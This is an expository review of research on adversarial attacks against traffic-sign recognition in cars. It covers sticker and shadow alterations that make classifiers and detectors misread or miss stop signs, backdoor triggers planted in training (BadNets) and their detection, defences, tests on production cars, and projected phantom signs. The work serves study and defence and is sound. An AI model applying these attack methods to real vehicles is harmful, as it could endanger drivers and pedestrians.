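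They printed stop signs altered with three existing methods and photographed them from half a metre and a metre and a half. They ran the photographs through YOLO, a widely used detector that finds and labels many kinds of object in a full image. With the method that worked best at half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at that distance, against 65% of the clean ones. From a metre and a half, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the alteration had almost no effect. They also drove a Lincoln MKZ towards printed signs mounted on a real stop sign. YOLO rarely mislabelled an altered sign, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames.

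The drive is reasonable evidence that those three methods did not work on the road. The photographs are weaker evidence, because YOLO missed nearly three-quarters of the clean signs at the longer distance, leaving few detections for an alteration to disrupt. None of the methods was designed to work across many views. Lu and colleagues noted this and asked whether anyone could make an alteration that did. The block stickers showed that this was possible against classifiers.

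In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported their tests of the Michigan and Washington team's signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the team's published pictures and videos through the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected every altered stop sign in the pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones.

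Lu and colleagues thought the original experiment had made the task too easy. Cropping an image closely to the sign and resizing it makes a sign 40 feet away look much like one 10 feet away, which removes most of the variation that the alteration was supposed to survive. A real detector places its boxes less exactly, so the pattern would have to work wherever it fell within the box. The classifiers also used only 32 × 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 × 64, so an attacker has more of the sign to overcome.

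The random-crop test partly supports the argument about boxes, since the targeted success rate fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. But misreadings still occurred, so careful cropping doesn't fully explain them.

Lu and colleagues went too far in claiming that no application needs a classifier for closely cropped signs. The dashboard system that Mishra and colleagues built has a detector that finds signs of any type and a separate classifier that identifies them. In a car with such a system, an altered sign can fool the classifier even if the detector works perfectly. The October test also tested transfer, because the team had computed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Those particular stickers didn't carry over to two quite different networks, but this doesn't rule out an alteration computed for a detector. Lu and colleagues said only that there was no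 evidence of one yet.

Within two months, both sides had produced evidence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) created stop signs that Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled when the signs were pasted digitally into videos. Printed versions were less successful, and two of the three posters only occasionally misled the detector when placed on a real sign. The detector missed the third, which had a much more extreme pattern, in a drive-by video, although poor contrast with the tree behind it may have contributed.

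In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues conceded in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that detectors were harder to mislead than classifiers. They also showed a video in which YOLO found their newly altered stop sign only from close up. Their full account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), extended the method to YOLO v2.

A detector is harder to fool because it makes many predictions. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. It reports a stop sign if any box has a high enough score for "stop sign". The extended method was therefore designed to lower the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image. It also moved and rotated the sign at random during the computation, because early versions failed whenever the sign appeared elsewhere in the image.

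The team recorded video starting 30 feet from the sign and continuing until it left the picture, then counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test transfer.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
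| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

With a majority vote over all the outdoor frames, YOLO v2 would have missed the stop sign, but Faster R-CNN would have found it. The stickers' 19% is the most relevant figure in the table for an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses, and it is not very threatening.

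The team measured these rates less strictly than those in the classifier experiment, counting every missed frame as a success even if the detector would also have missed a clean sign. Some frames show only part of the sign, and the version of Faster R-CNN they used reports an object only if its confidence is at least 80%.

The 30-foot range is a bigger limitation. With a one-second reaction and hard braking, a car can stop within 30 feet only at about 14 mph or less, so a faster car would have to detect the sign before the point where these recordings start. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the alteration failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle hid its details and left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. That supports the original argument from Illinois, at least for detectors, since a car might well recognize the sign from far away and stop recognizing it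 only later.

The same paper describes stickers that made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that did not exist. The stickers, placed on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet, worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary.

Lu and colleagues correctly said that the 2017 signs did not mislead standard detectors, and their objection led to a better experiment. Their broader suggestion that a moving camera might make the problem practically unimportant was wrong. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), another team misled Faster R-CNN with openly visible changes to stop signs. Neither side tested a complete driving system, which Eykholt and colleagues listed as an open question.

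### Easier ways to remove a stop sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could simply put a bag over it or knock it down. It adds that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack a sign they should have.

This is a good reason to doubt that many criminals would bother computing stickers, but some of the problem remains. Software that copes with a missing sign may not cope with a stop sign that the car reads as "speed limit 80", because the car then has false information rather than none. People would also probably report a fallen stop sign sooner than one with a few stickers. How much sooner depends on whether they take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, which the 2017 team assumed but did not test.

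### What press accounts added

The experiment showed that one fixed alteration to a real sign can make a classifier output the attacker's chosen label from most positions, if the attacker has the network's weights and the image is cropped to the sign. A changing view therefore does not by itself protect a classifier. This finding was new in 2017, and the results are too consistent to be due to chance, even with 15 photographs per test.

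The team had trained both networks themselves on public images, but many reports presented the results as a finding about cars. Autoblog (2017) said researchers had worked out how to "hack self-driving cars". The Drive's *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs* attributed the errors to the image-processing software in autonomous cars. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went furthest, claiming that the researchers had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and run their tests on it.

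Other accounts were more careful. Fortune's *researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) warned that the demonstration had not used any commercial self-driving or vision system and that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's own summary, *robust physical world attacks on machine learning modules*, correctly described the target as a road-sign classifier.

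The reported success rates caused some of the confusion. The early abstract, which Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) reproduced, gave a 100% success rate for the altered "right turn" sign because it counted either "stop" or "added lane" as a success. When the team later counted only "stop", the rate was 73%. A reader who saw two figures of 100% in a post about self-driving cars could easily have concluded that the stickers always worked on cars, but the figures came from tests of two small networks on hand-cropped photographs.

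## Later studies of disturbances, hidden triggers and defences

The 2017 stickers were deliberate alterations computed for one network. Rain, dirt and shade change how a sign looks far more often, and later researchers measured how much these ordinary disturbances reduce accuracy. Others studied networks that someone had sabotaged during training, or tried to build networks that still recognise altered signs.

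### Blur, weather and dirt

GTSRB is poorly suited to measuring the effect of rain, because its images have no weather labels and no two show the same view both wet and dry. For *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) took video of 14 types of sign on Belgian roads and used a film-effects program to simulate 12 disturbances, each at five levels of severity. The same signs therefore appear with and without each disturbance.

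They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 undisturbed images. One was a small convolutional network, and the other six applied older methods to an image's brightness, colours or edges. They tested these on 3,334 images for each disturbance and level, or 200,040 in all, from videos they had kept out of training.

| Disturbance | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codec errors, which displace parts of the picture | at least 30% at the mildest level and 46% at the worst |
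| Lens blur, Gaussian blur, overexposure | at least 27% when severe |
| Loss of colour | at least 10% when severe, for methods using colour or edges |
| Shadow | slight |
| Darkening | a few per cent at most |

The worst disturbances erase or move the fine detail that distinguishes one sign from another. Much of the damage from rain occurred at the mildest level, because even light rain put drops in front of the sign.

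Darkening the images did little harm because the software evened out each image's brightness before classifying it. This result may not hold for real night driving, since a darkened daylight picture lacks the glare of headlights and the grain of a real night image. The detector that Mishra and colleagues tested missed many signs on unlit roads.

Adding disturbed images to the training set helped only when they showed new views. Temel and colleagues first added 3,080 disturbed copies of real images already in the set, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. They then added the same number of images from a video-game engine, which showed signs from new angles and in new light. Accuracy rose in 72 of the 84 combinations of method and disturbance, and by 2.2% on average for the convolutional network. Adding flipped copies lowered accuracy by 6.78%. This is unsurprising, since a mirrored "no left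 turn" sign looks like "no right turn".

These classifiers were basic even in 2017. Modern networks are less affected by lost detail, but their scores still drop. Zhao and colleagues tested their networks separately on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 92.6% on the whole test set and 87.7% on the small crops. The best of the ordinary networks, ConvNeXt, fell from 94.3% to 90.9%.

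### Shadows, from accident to attack

Shadow was one of the mildest disturbances in *CURE-TSR*, but Zhong and colleagues greatly reduced the accuracy of LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN by choosing where the shadow fell.

Their software darkened a triangle on each test image. It multiplied the lightness inside the triangle by 0.43, the average ratio in a sample of 400 photographs of real shadows. It then moved the triangle's corners to lower the network's confidence in the correct label, and stopped when the label changed or it ran out of attempts. This search changed the label of 98.2% of the LISA images and 90.5% of the GTSRB images. With a fainter shadow, using a factor of 0.7, the rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

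The search needed the network's confidence scores but not its weights. This is less knowledge than the 2017 team used, but more than a passer-by has, because a car does not display its confidence scores. A successful search took about 91 tries on LISA-CNN and 127 on GTSRB-CNN.

Outdoors, the team used a piece of cardboard to shade a real 25 mph sign and filmed it as the camera approached. The network misread all 220 frames and labelled 211 of them "speed limit 35", so a vote across frames would also have given the wrong answer. As in the main 2017 tests, a person cropped the sign by hand. Indoors, the team used a torch in a dark stairwell, and the network misread 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four speed-limit signs.

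A simulation of the sun's movement helps to reconcile these results with the mild effect in *CURE-TSR*. As a shadow moved across a German 30 km/h sign, the network classified it as 80 for two minutes and as 20 for another 45 seconds, but classified it correctly before and after. On all eight signs in the simulation, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. A natural shadow could fall in a harmful place by chance, but it would probably not stay there long. A network can do well on average shadows and still fail on the worst possible one.

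### Hidden triggers

An attacker who controls a network's training can build in a weakness and exploit it later without computing a pattern. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with a sign detector trained on 8,612 American images from the LISA group. The detector sorted signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The researchers added copies of stop signs bearing a small mark, or trigger, to the training set and labelled them as speed limits. The network learned to classify ordinary stop signs correctly but to classify those with the trigger as speed limits.

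| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three sabotaged networks. Checking each class might have raised doubts about one of them, the network with the bomb trigger, which classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the network trained without sabotage.

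Gu and colleagues also made a version that gave marked signs a random wrong label. They tested a normally trained network on signs with the same yellow square, a comparison that the 2017 sticker experiment lacked. That network still got 82.0% right, compared with 1.3% for the sabotaged network, so covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the effect. The test on a real sign used only one photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, which the network labelled a speed limit with 95% confidence.

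People who buy or download a network often retrain its last layers for their own task. The researchers did this with clean images of Swedish signs to test whether the trigger would survive. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of marked ones, while a network originally trained without the trigger scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining had weakened the trigger without removing it. When the researchers amplified the units that responded to the mark before retraining, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might notice.

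Gu and colleagues then examined a popular website for sharing trained networks. Twenty-two of the linked entries had no checksum, a short code that lets a user confirm a file is the original. One well-known network had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned this. They recommended using trusted sources and digital signatures.

The difficult part of attacking a car this way is getting access to the training data or the finished network at a carmaker or supplier. After that, the attacker only needs to put an ordinary sticky note on a sign. Road tests would not reveal the problem unless a test sign happened to carry the trigger.

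### Why GTSRB became a test for finding triggers

To test a method for finding triggers, researchers need many networks, some with hidden triggers and some without. GTSRB is convenient for this because training a network on it takes little compute. *BadNets* used American signs, but *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), used GTSRB as one of its test cases.

One defence relies on a hidden trigger being a shortcut to a particular label. For each of the 43 labels, the software computes the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to nearly every image. A clean network needs a fairly large patch for any label, but if a trigger has been planted, its target label needs a patch only about the size of the trigger. The software therefore looks for a label whose patch is unusually small.

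It judges whether a patch is unusually small using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. If the median patch is 100 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 20, the software multiplies 20 by a standard constant, 1.4826, to get 29.7. A label with a patch of only 15 pixels is 85 below the median, so its score is 85 / 29.7, or about 2.9. Any score above 2 counts as suspicious. On GTSRB, the method flagged only the sabotaged label, and it reconstructed a patch of 14.7 pixels where the real trigger had 16.

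The software can also use the reconstructed patch to repair the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues put the patch on a fifth of a small sample of training images, kept the correct labels, and retrained the network briefly. The trigger's success rate dropped from 97.4% to 0.14%. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped from 96.5% to 92.9%, which would mean about 450 more misread images on GTSRB's full test set. Most of this loss probably came from retraining on so few images, because retraining on the same sample without the patch lowered accuracy even more. Retraining without the patch also left the trigger working 95.7% of the time.

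The researchers also looked for ways to defeat their own method. It stopped detecting triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, and it was less reliable when more than eight of the 43 labels had triggers. The standard search is also designed for triggers that work on every type of sign, but the main attack in *BadNets* affected only stop signs. Finding such a trigger requires a separate search for every pair of true and false labels, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

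*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) describes a faster check for backdoors, tested on thousands of networks trained on four datasets, including GTSRB. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI. Its first three rounds each supplied between 1,000 and 1,104 sign classifiers, half of them sabotaged, according to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020). The classifiers were trained on images of artificial signs pasted onto road scenes. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026.

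These studies have not settled whether a buyer can trust a network. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences in 11,492 evaluations. They describe an arms race in which each new attack or defence is soon defeated by a method designed to counter it, and they complain that researchers often test new methods against too few old ones.

### Training on altered signs

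The most direct defence against altered signs is to include them in the training set with the correct labels. In adversarial training, the full form of this defence, the software searches for the most damaging change to each training image within a set limit, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The type of change used in training also matters. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, one of the studies that retrained LISA-CNN, used small computed rectangles, which resemble stickers more than faint changes to every pixel do.

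Zhong and colleagues tried a cheaper version against shadows. Finding the worst shadow for every image in every round of training would have taken too long, so they gave each image a random shadow instead. They then ran their original search against the retrained networks:

| Network | Ordinary images, before → after | Images that resisted the search, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% → 99.56% | 1.73% → 40.93% |
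| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% → 98.91% | 9.53% → 25.57% |

The defence cost less than a tenth of a percentage point of ordinary accuracy and made a real difference, but the search still defeated both networks on most images. (This LISA-CNN is the 16-class version, not the original one with 91% accuracy.)

The 41% figure probably overstates the protection. Successful searches on the retrained LISA-CNN took about 850 tries on average, up from 91, so a longer search might well have fooled the network on more images. More complicated shadows would also help an attacker. On GTSRB-CNN without the defence, using a nine-sided shape instead of a triangle raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.6%. The team tested the retrained networks only on digital images, and only with the attack that inspired the defence. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the alteration around it,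 would be a much better test. There is no particular reason to expect training on shadows to protect a network against stickers.

### Guarantees

A guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every possible change up to a certain size, including those that nobody has thought of. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, explain the best-known method, randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image cannot overturn the result. The safe distance is:

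R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop" and 10% "speed limit 80". Then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

That is far smaller than the change a sticker makes. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so turning a single pixel from black to white in all three colours already gives a distance of 1.73. The guarantee covers faint changes spread over the whole sign, which are hard to print and harder for a distant camera to pick up, but not a piece of black tape.

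A guarantee against patches needs a different argument, based on counting. Suppose the software divides a 32-pixel-wide image into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide, with the last few wrapping around the edge. It classifies each strip separately and chooses the most common result. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight strips. If 25 strips are classified as "stop" and seven as "speed limit 80", the patch can change at most eight results, so "stop" still wins by at least 17 to 15, whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

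Using narrow strips is likely to reduce accuracy on unaltered signs, because each strip shows very little of the sign. A few red strips may be enough to recognize a stop sign, but telling a 30 from an 80 is much harder. The guarantee also fails if the patch is wider than the designer assumed, or if several stickers together touch too many strips.

### Checks outside the classifier

A car can also compare the label with other evidence. If the classifier outputs "speed limit 45" for an octagonal plate, a simple shape check would reveal the error. This check would catch the main 2017 attack on LISA-CNN, but neither shape nor colour would expose the shadow attack that changed the label from speed limit 25 to 35, because both signs are white rectangles.

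An up-to-date map can catch both errors, but the car then has to choose between the map and its sign recognition. This is fairly easy for stop signs, since the car can stop whenever either one indicates a stop sign, though some of those stops will be needless.

### Newer attacks and larger models

In 2025, Yan and Yin described a decade of rapidly growing research on altered inputs and suggested that the valuable scientific problems might be running out. They named adversarial training and randomised smoothing, both already several years old, as the two promising directions for defence.

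Attacks have improved more clearly. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confined its alterations to the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them, and reached a success rate of up to 90%. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that networks read as signs. These worked in 83.3% of physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting, about 3.6 times the rate of an earlier generator-based method. They also worked on other networks, including the systems in two production cars. Because the pictures create a false sign rather than hide a real one, the likely harm is needless braking.

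Vision-language models might seem a natural remedy, because such a model has learned about stop signs from far more than a few thousand crops. Zhao and colleagues compared four older open models with ordinary networks after training all of them on their large sign collection. Two of each kind show the pattern:

| Network | All test images | Crops under 30 × 30 pixels | Rarest signs | Billions of operations per image |
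|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (ordinary, small) | 92.7% | 87.9% | 80.9% | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt (ordinary) | 94.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 8.7 |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 95.3% | 93.1% | 92.9% | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language) | 94.1% | 89.3% | 86.6% | 6,217 |

CLIP was clearly the best, especially on rare signs. It also led on nine of ten collections held out of training. The exception was GTSRB, where ResNet50 got 94.9% and CLIP 94.3%. But working with language does not explain all of CLIP's advantage, because LLaVA, which writes its answer as text, did slightly worse than ConvNeXt. LLaVA also needed about 700 times as much computation as ConvNeXt, which matters because a car has to classify signs many times a second on a small computer.

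Without training on signs, and with 454 classes to choose from, CLIP got 6.6% of the signs right, LLaVA 10.6% and BLIP 14.3%. Models have improved greatly since these three came out, so the low scores don't apply to current ones.

The comparison also covered small, rare and foreign signs but not deliberately altered ones, so it does not show whether vision-language models resist stickers better. In LLaVA, the language model receives a visual network's summary of the picture. If a sticker corrupts that summary, even extensive knowledge of road signs may not help.

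End-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into driving decisions, are harder still to compare. Ji and colleagues give Tesla's Full Self-Driving as an example. Such networks need not label each sign, so there may be no classification accuracy to measure. A tester has to put up a stop sign and see whether the car stops. This is a better test of safety, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to identify, since the network may have missed the sign or recognized it and still not stopped the car.

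### From 32-pixel crops to a moving car

Zhao and colleagues warn that high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to real driving. One reason is that the classifier is only part of the system. If a detector finds 80% of signs in heavy rain and the classifier reads 90% of those correctly, the car reads 72% of all signs correctly. Halving the classifier's errors would raise that to 76%, while halving the detector's misses would raise it to 81%. Tests on images already cropped to the sign would not measure the improvement in detection.

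Voting across frames already corrects occasional errors from blur, so a classifier that copes better with blur adds little. When a sign has been altered, the misclassified frames tend to get the same wrong label, as 96% of them did in the outdoor shadow test. If a defence raised the share of correct frames from 2% to 41%, and the remaining 59% all had the same wrong label, the car would still output that label. Another ten percentage points would reverse the vote, so a modest gain on crops could affect the car's output more than the much larger gain before it.

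## Tests of altered signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues drove four recent car models past altered stop signs to find out whether the cars would miss them, and presented the study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They list two earlier studies that tested altered signs on a production car. Each used a single model, and one did not identify it.

A paper can name a car without testing its software. For *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), researchers drove a Tesla Model Y past signs painted with fluorescent ink and lit by an ultraviolet lamp. A dashcam recorded the drive, and a separate computer ran the sign recognition, so the results describe the networks on that computer and not Tesla's own system. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, judged success by what the car itself displayed.

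### Thirty combinations

The team names five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It tested four of these, labelled C1 to C4, but does not say which model each label refers to. C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed-limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

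All the alterations were hiding attacks, which are stickers designed to make a detector miss the sign. The team chose three published methods whose stickers had already worked on networks other than the one used to compute them. Eykholt's team developed RP2 for detectors in 2018, and SIB dates from 2019. FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which reported fooling the sign recognition of one new car.

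Outsiders do not have a carmaker's model weights, so the team computed each set of stickers on a substitute model, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and hoped that the attack would transfer to the car. None of the three methods had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They came close to the published success rates for two methods, and their version of SIB did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%).

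The tests covered all 30 combinations of five pairs, three methods and two stand-ins. For each combination, the team drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a 25 mph sign succeeded if the new limit did not appear as the car went by.

| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stickers computed on YOLO v5 | Stickers computed on Faster R-CNN |
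|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 worked | 1 of 5 worked |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 worked | 0 of 5 worked |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 worked | 0 of 5 worked |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two, both against C2's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three runs. C2 still read the altered speed-limit signs.

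The published transfer rates did not predict which method would work on a car. FTE had by far the highest rate but failed in every test, while RP2 had the lowest and completely hid the stop sign from C2.

The 6.67% is a share of combinations, not an attacker's chance of success, and it would change with a different mix of cars. Two of the six sticker designs for stop signs worked on C2 every time, and an attacker who owned a C2 could find them by trying all six in an afternoon. These results would not help an attacker who wanted to affect every passing car.

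### How far the results stretch

Three runs are very few, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and three failures with anything from 0% to 71%. These intervals can be calculated for identical results as easily as for mixed ones, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to argue that results without variation need no further statistical test. They have a better practical reason for doing only three runs, which is that testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and with many more runs the daylight would have changed between the first sign and the last.

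The failures are stronger evidence together than individually. If all 84 runs in the 28 unsuccessful combinations were independent and had the same chance of success, that chance would probably be below about 4%. The runs are not independent, because many share a car or a sticker design, but a method that often worked on cars in general would be unlikely to fail this consistently.

The team estimates that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That looks too high, because the team counted all five brands after testing only four, and assumed that one model represents every car its brand sells. If the untested brand were Toyota, the share would fall to about 19%.

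C2's software is closed, so the reason it was vulnerable is unknown. Its maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or may use an older network. Map data can't explain the failures on the other cars, since no map lists a stop sign that researchers have just put up on a roof. The team informed all four manufacturers and agreed to keep the cars anonymous. Because of that anonymity, outsiders can't repeat the test on C2 or check whether its maker has corrected the weakness.

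### A sign that the car remembers

Because the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues looked for something in the cars that the academic tests had left out. They parked each car, held a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been.

C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every run, even after a minute. C2 displayed the stop sign until it passed the sign's location, then removed it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only when they passed the sign's location, where a real limit would begin. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most, so these cars must have stored the sign with its position, which the team calls spatial memorization. C1 lacked this feature and did not retain the stop sign in any run.

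Because one detection is enough to store a sign, real or false, memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car gets *n* independent chances to read a sign on its approach, and an alteration spoils each one with probability *p*. Hiding the sign requires spoiling all of them:

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

If each chance instead produces a false sign with probability *p*, the attack fails only if all *n* chances fail:

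chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the hiding attack works on about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰), and the false sign works on nearly all of them. With p = 0.5, the hiding attack works on about 0.1% of approaches, while the false sign still works on 99.9%.

Real frames are not independent, since a pattern that misleads the network at 20 metres will probably do so at 19. If all ten chances always succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work 90% of the time. The success rate is therefore between 35% and 90% for hiding, and between 90% and nearly 100% for the false sign. C2 may be close to the fully correlated case, since two sets of stickers made every chance fail in three runs out of three.

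Memory can't account for the differences between the four cars, because the car without it was never fooled and the car that was fooled has it. Memory may still explain why some attacks failed on C3 and C4, but the experiment did not test any car with its memory both on and off.

The rooftop speed also matters. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and just over three at 35 mph. If it needs half a second to register a sign, it has roughly 45 chances to do so at 5 mph and six at 35 mph. With p = 0.9, the simple model gives the hiding attack a success rate of under 1% at 5 mph and 53% at 35 mph. Correlation between frames would narrow the gap, but stickers that failed on the roof could well do better on a real street.

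### Scoring a whole approach

Earlier studies mostly scored an attack by its average success over frames or distances. In Wang and colleagues' simplest example, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average is 50%. But on a car that remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack with that record never succeeds, while a false sign always does.

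Their replacement scores estimate success over the whole approach. They divide the distance *d* at which a network can detect a clean sign into *k* equal segments and measure the attack's success rate in each, f₁ to f_k. A car at speed *v* that needs time *t* to memorise a sign gets m = d / (v × t) chances. The scores are:

hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)^(m/k)

false sign = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)]^(m/k)

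RP2, tested on the network it was computed for, had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in six five-metre segments, starting from the sign. The plain average is 56.8%, but the score estimates how often the attack would succeed at every chance the car gets to memorise the sign. At 30 mph, with half a second needed to memorise a sign, a car gets about 4.5 chances in 30 metres. The product of the six rates, 0.0065, is therefore raised to the power of 4.5/6, or 0.75, which gives a score of about 2%. The team averaged the score over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to a second, and got 6.6%.

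| Method | Own network, average over distances | Own network, whole approach | Six other networks, average over distances | Six other networks, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The figures in the last column are much closer to the 6.67% measured on cars than those in the original papers, and the team takes this as evidence that memory is a major factor. The support is modest because the scores assume 25 to 35 mph, whereas the cars drove at 5 mph, and one of the cars has no memory. The formula also treats the chances as independent, which makes hiding a sign look harder than it is.

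These scores reverse an earlier judgement about which attack is easier. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* concluded that hiding a sign carries over to other networks more readily than creating a false one, because hiding only has to remove features while a false sign has to imitate them. That can hold for a single frame without holding for a whole approach. With SIB on its own network, hiding had about three times the average success rate of creating a false sign, but over a whole approach hiding scored 45.1% and the false sign 87.6%. On other networks, hiding scored 12.4% over a whole approach and the false sign 64.2%.

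Refinements to false signs can also add little to their success over a car's whole approach. One design nests a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. It raised the average success rate of an RP2 false sign by 22 percentage points, but raised its score for the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%, because the plain version already worked at least once in almost every approach.

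The new hiding score suits a car that only displays signs on its dashboard better than one that has to brake for them, because it counts the attack as a failure whenever the car detects the sign before passing it, however late. RP2's stickers hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres and failed mostly within 15. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and hard braking, so it would often detect the sign and store it correctly but too late to stop.

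### Signs that are not there

Tests on production cars fit the prediction that false signs are easier to achieve. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make logo-like pictures, which worked in 97% of runs on two cars from leading brands. The team drove past each picture ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs. One car displayed a limit of 5 km/h and the other displayed a children-crossing sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the pictures contained a real sign.

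This rate is far higher than hiding attacks achieved on the four American-market cars, but the kind of attack may not be the only reason. The method is also newer, the cars may be different models, and nobody has tried both kinds of attack on the same car with equally good patterns.

Earlier work used ordinary pictures rather than computed patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) briefly showed pictures of signs and people with a projector or a digital billboard. A stop sign inserted into a billboard advertisement made a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, stop in the road. A projected speed limit sign made a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers, report a false limit. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), a drone projected the sign onto a building beside the road, and the Mobileye 630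 again reported a false limit.

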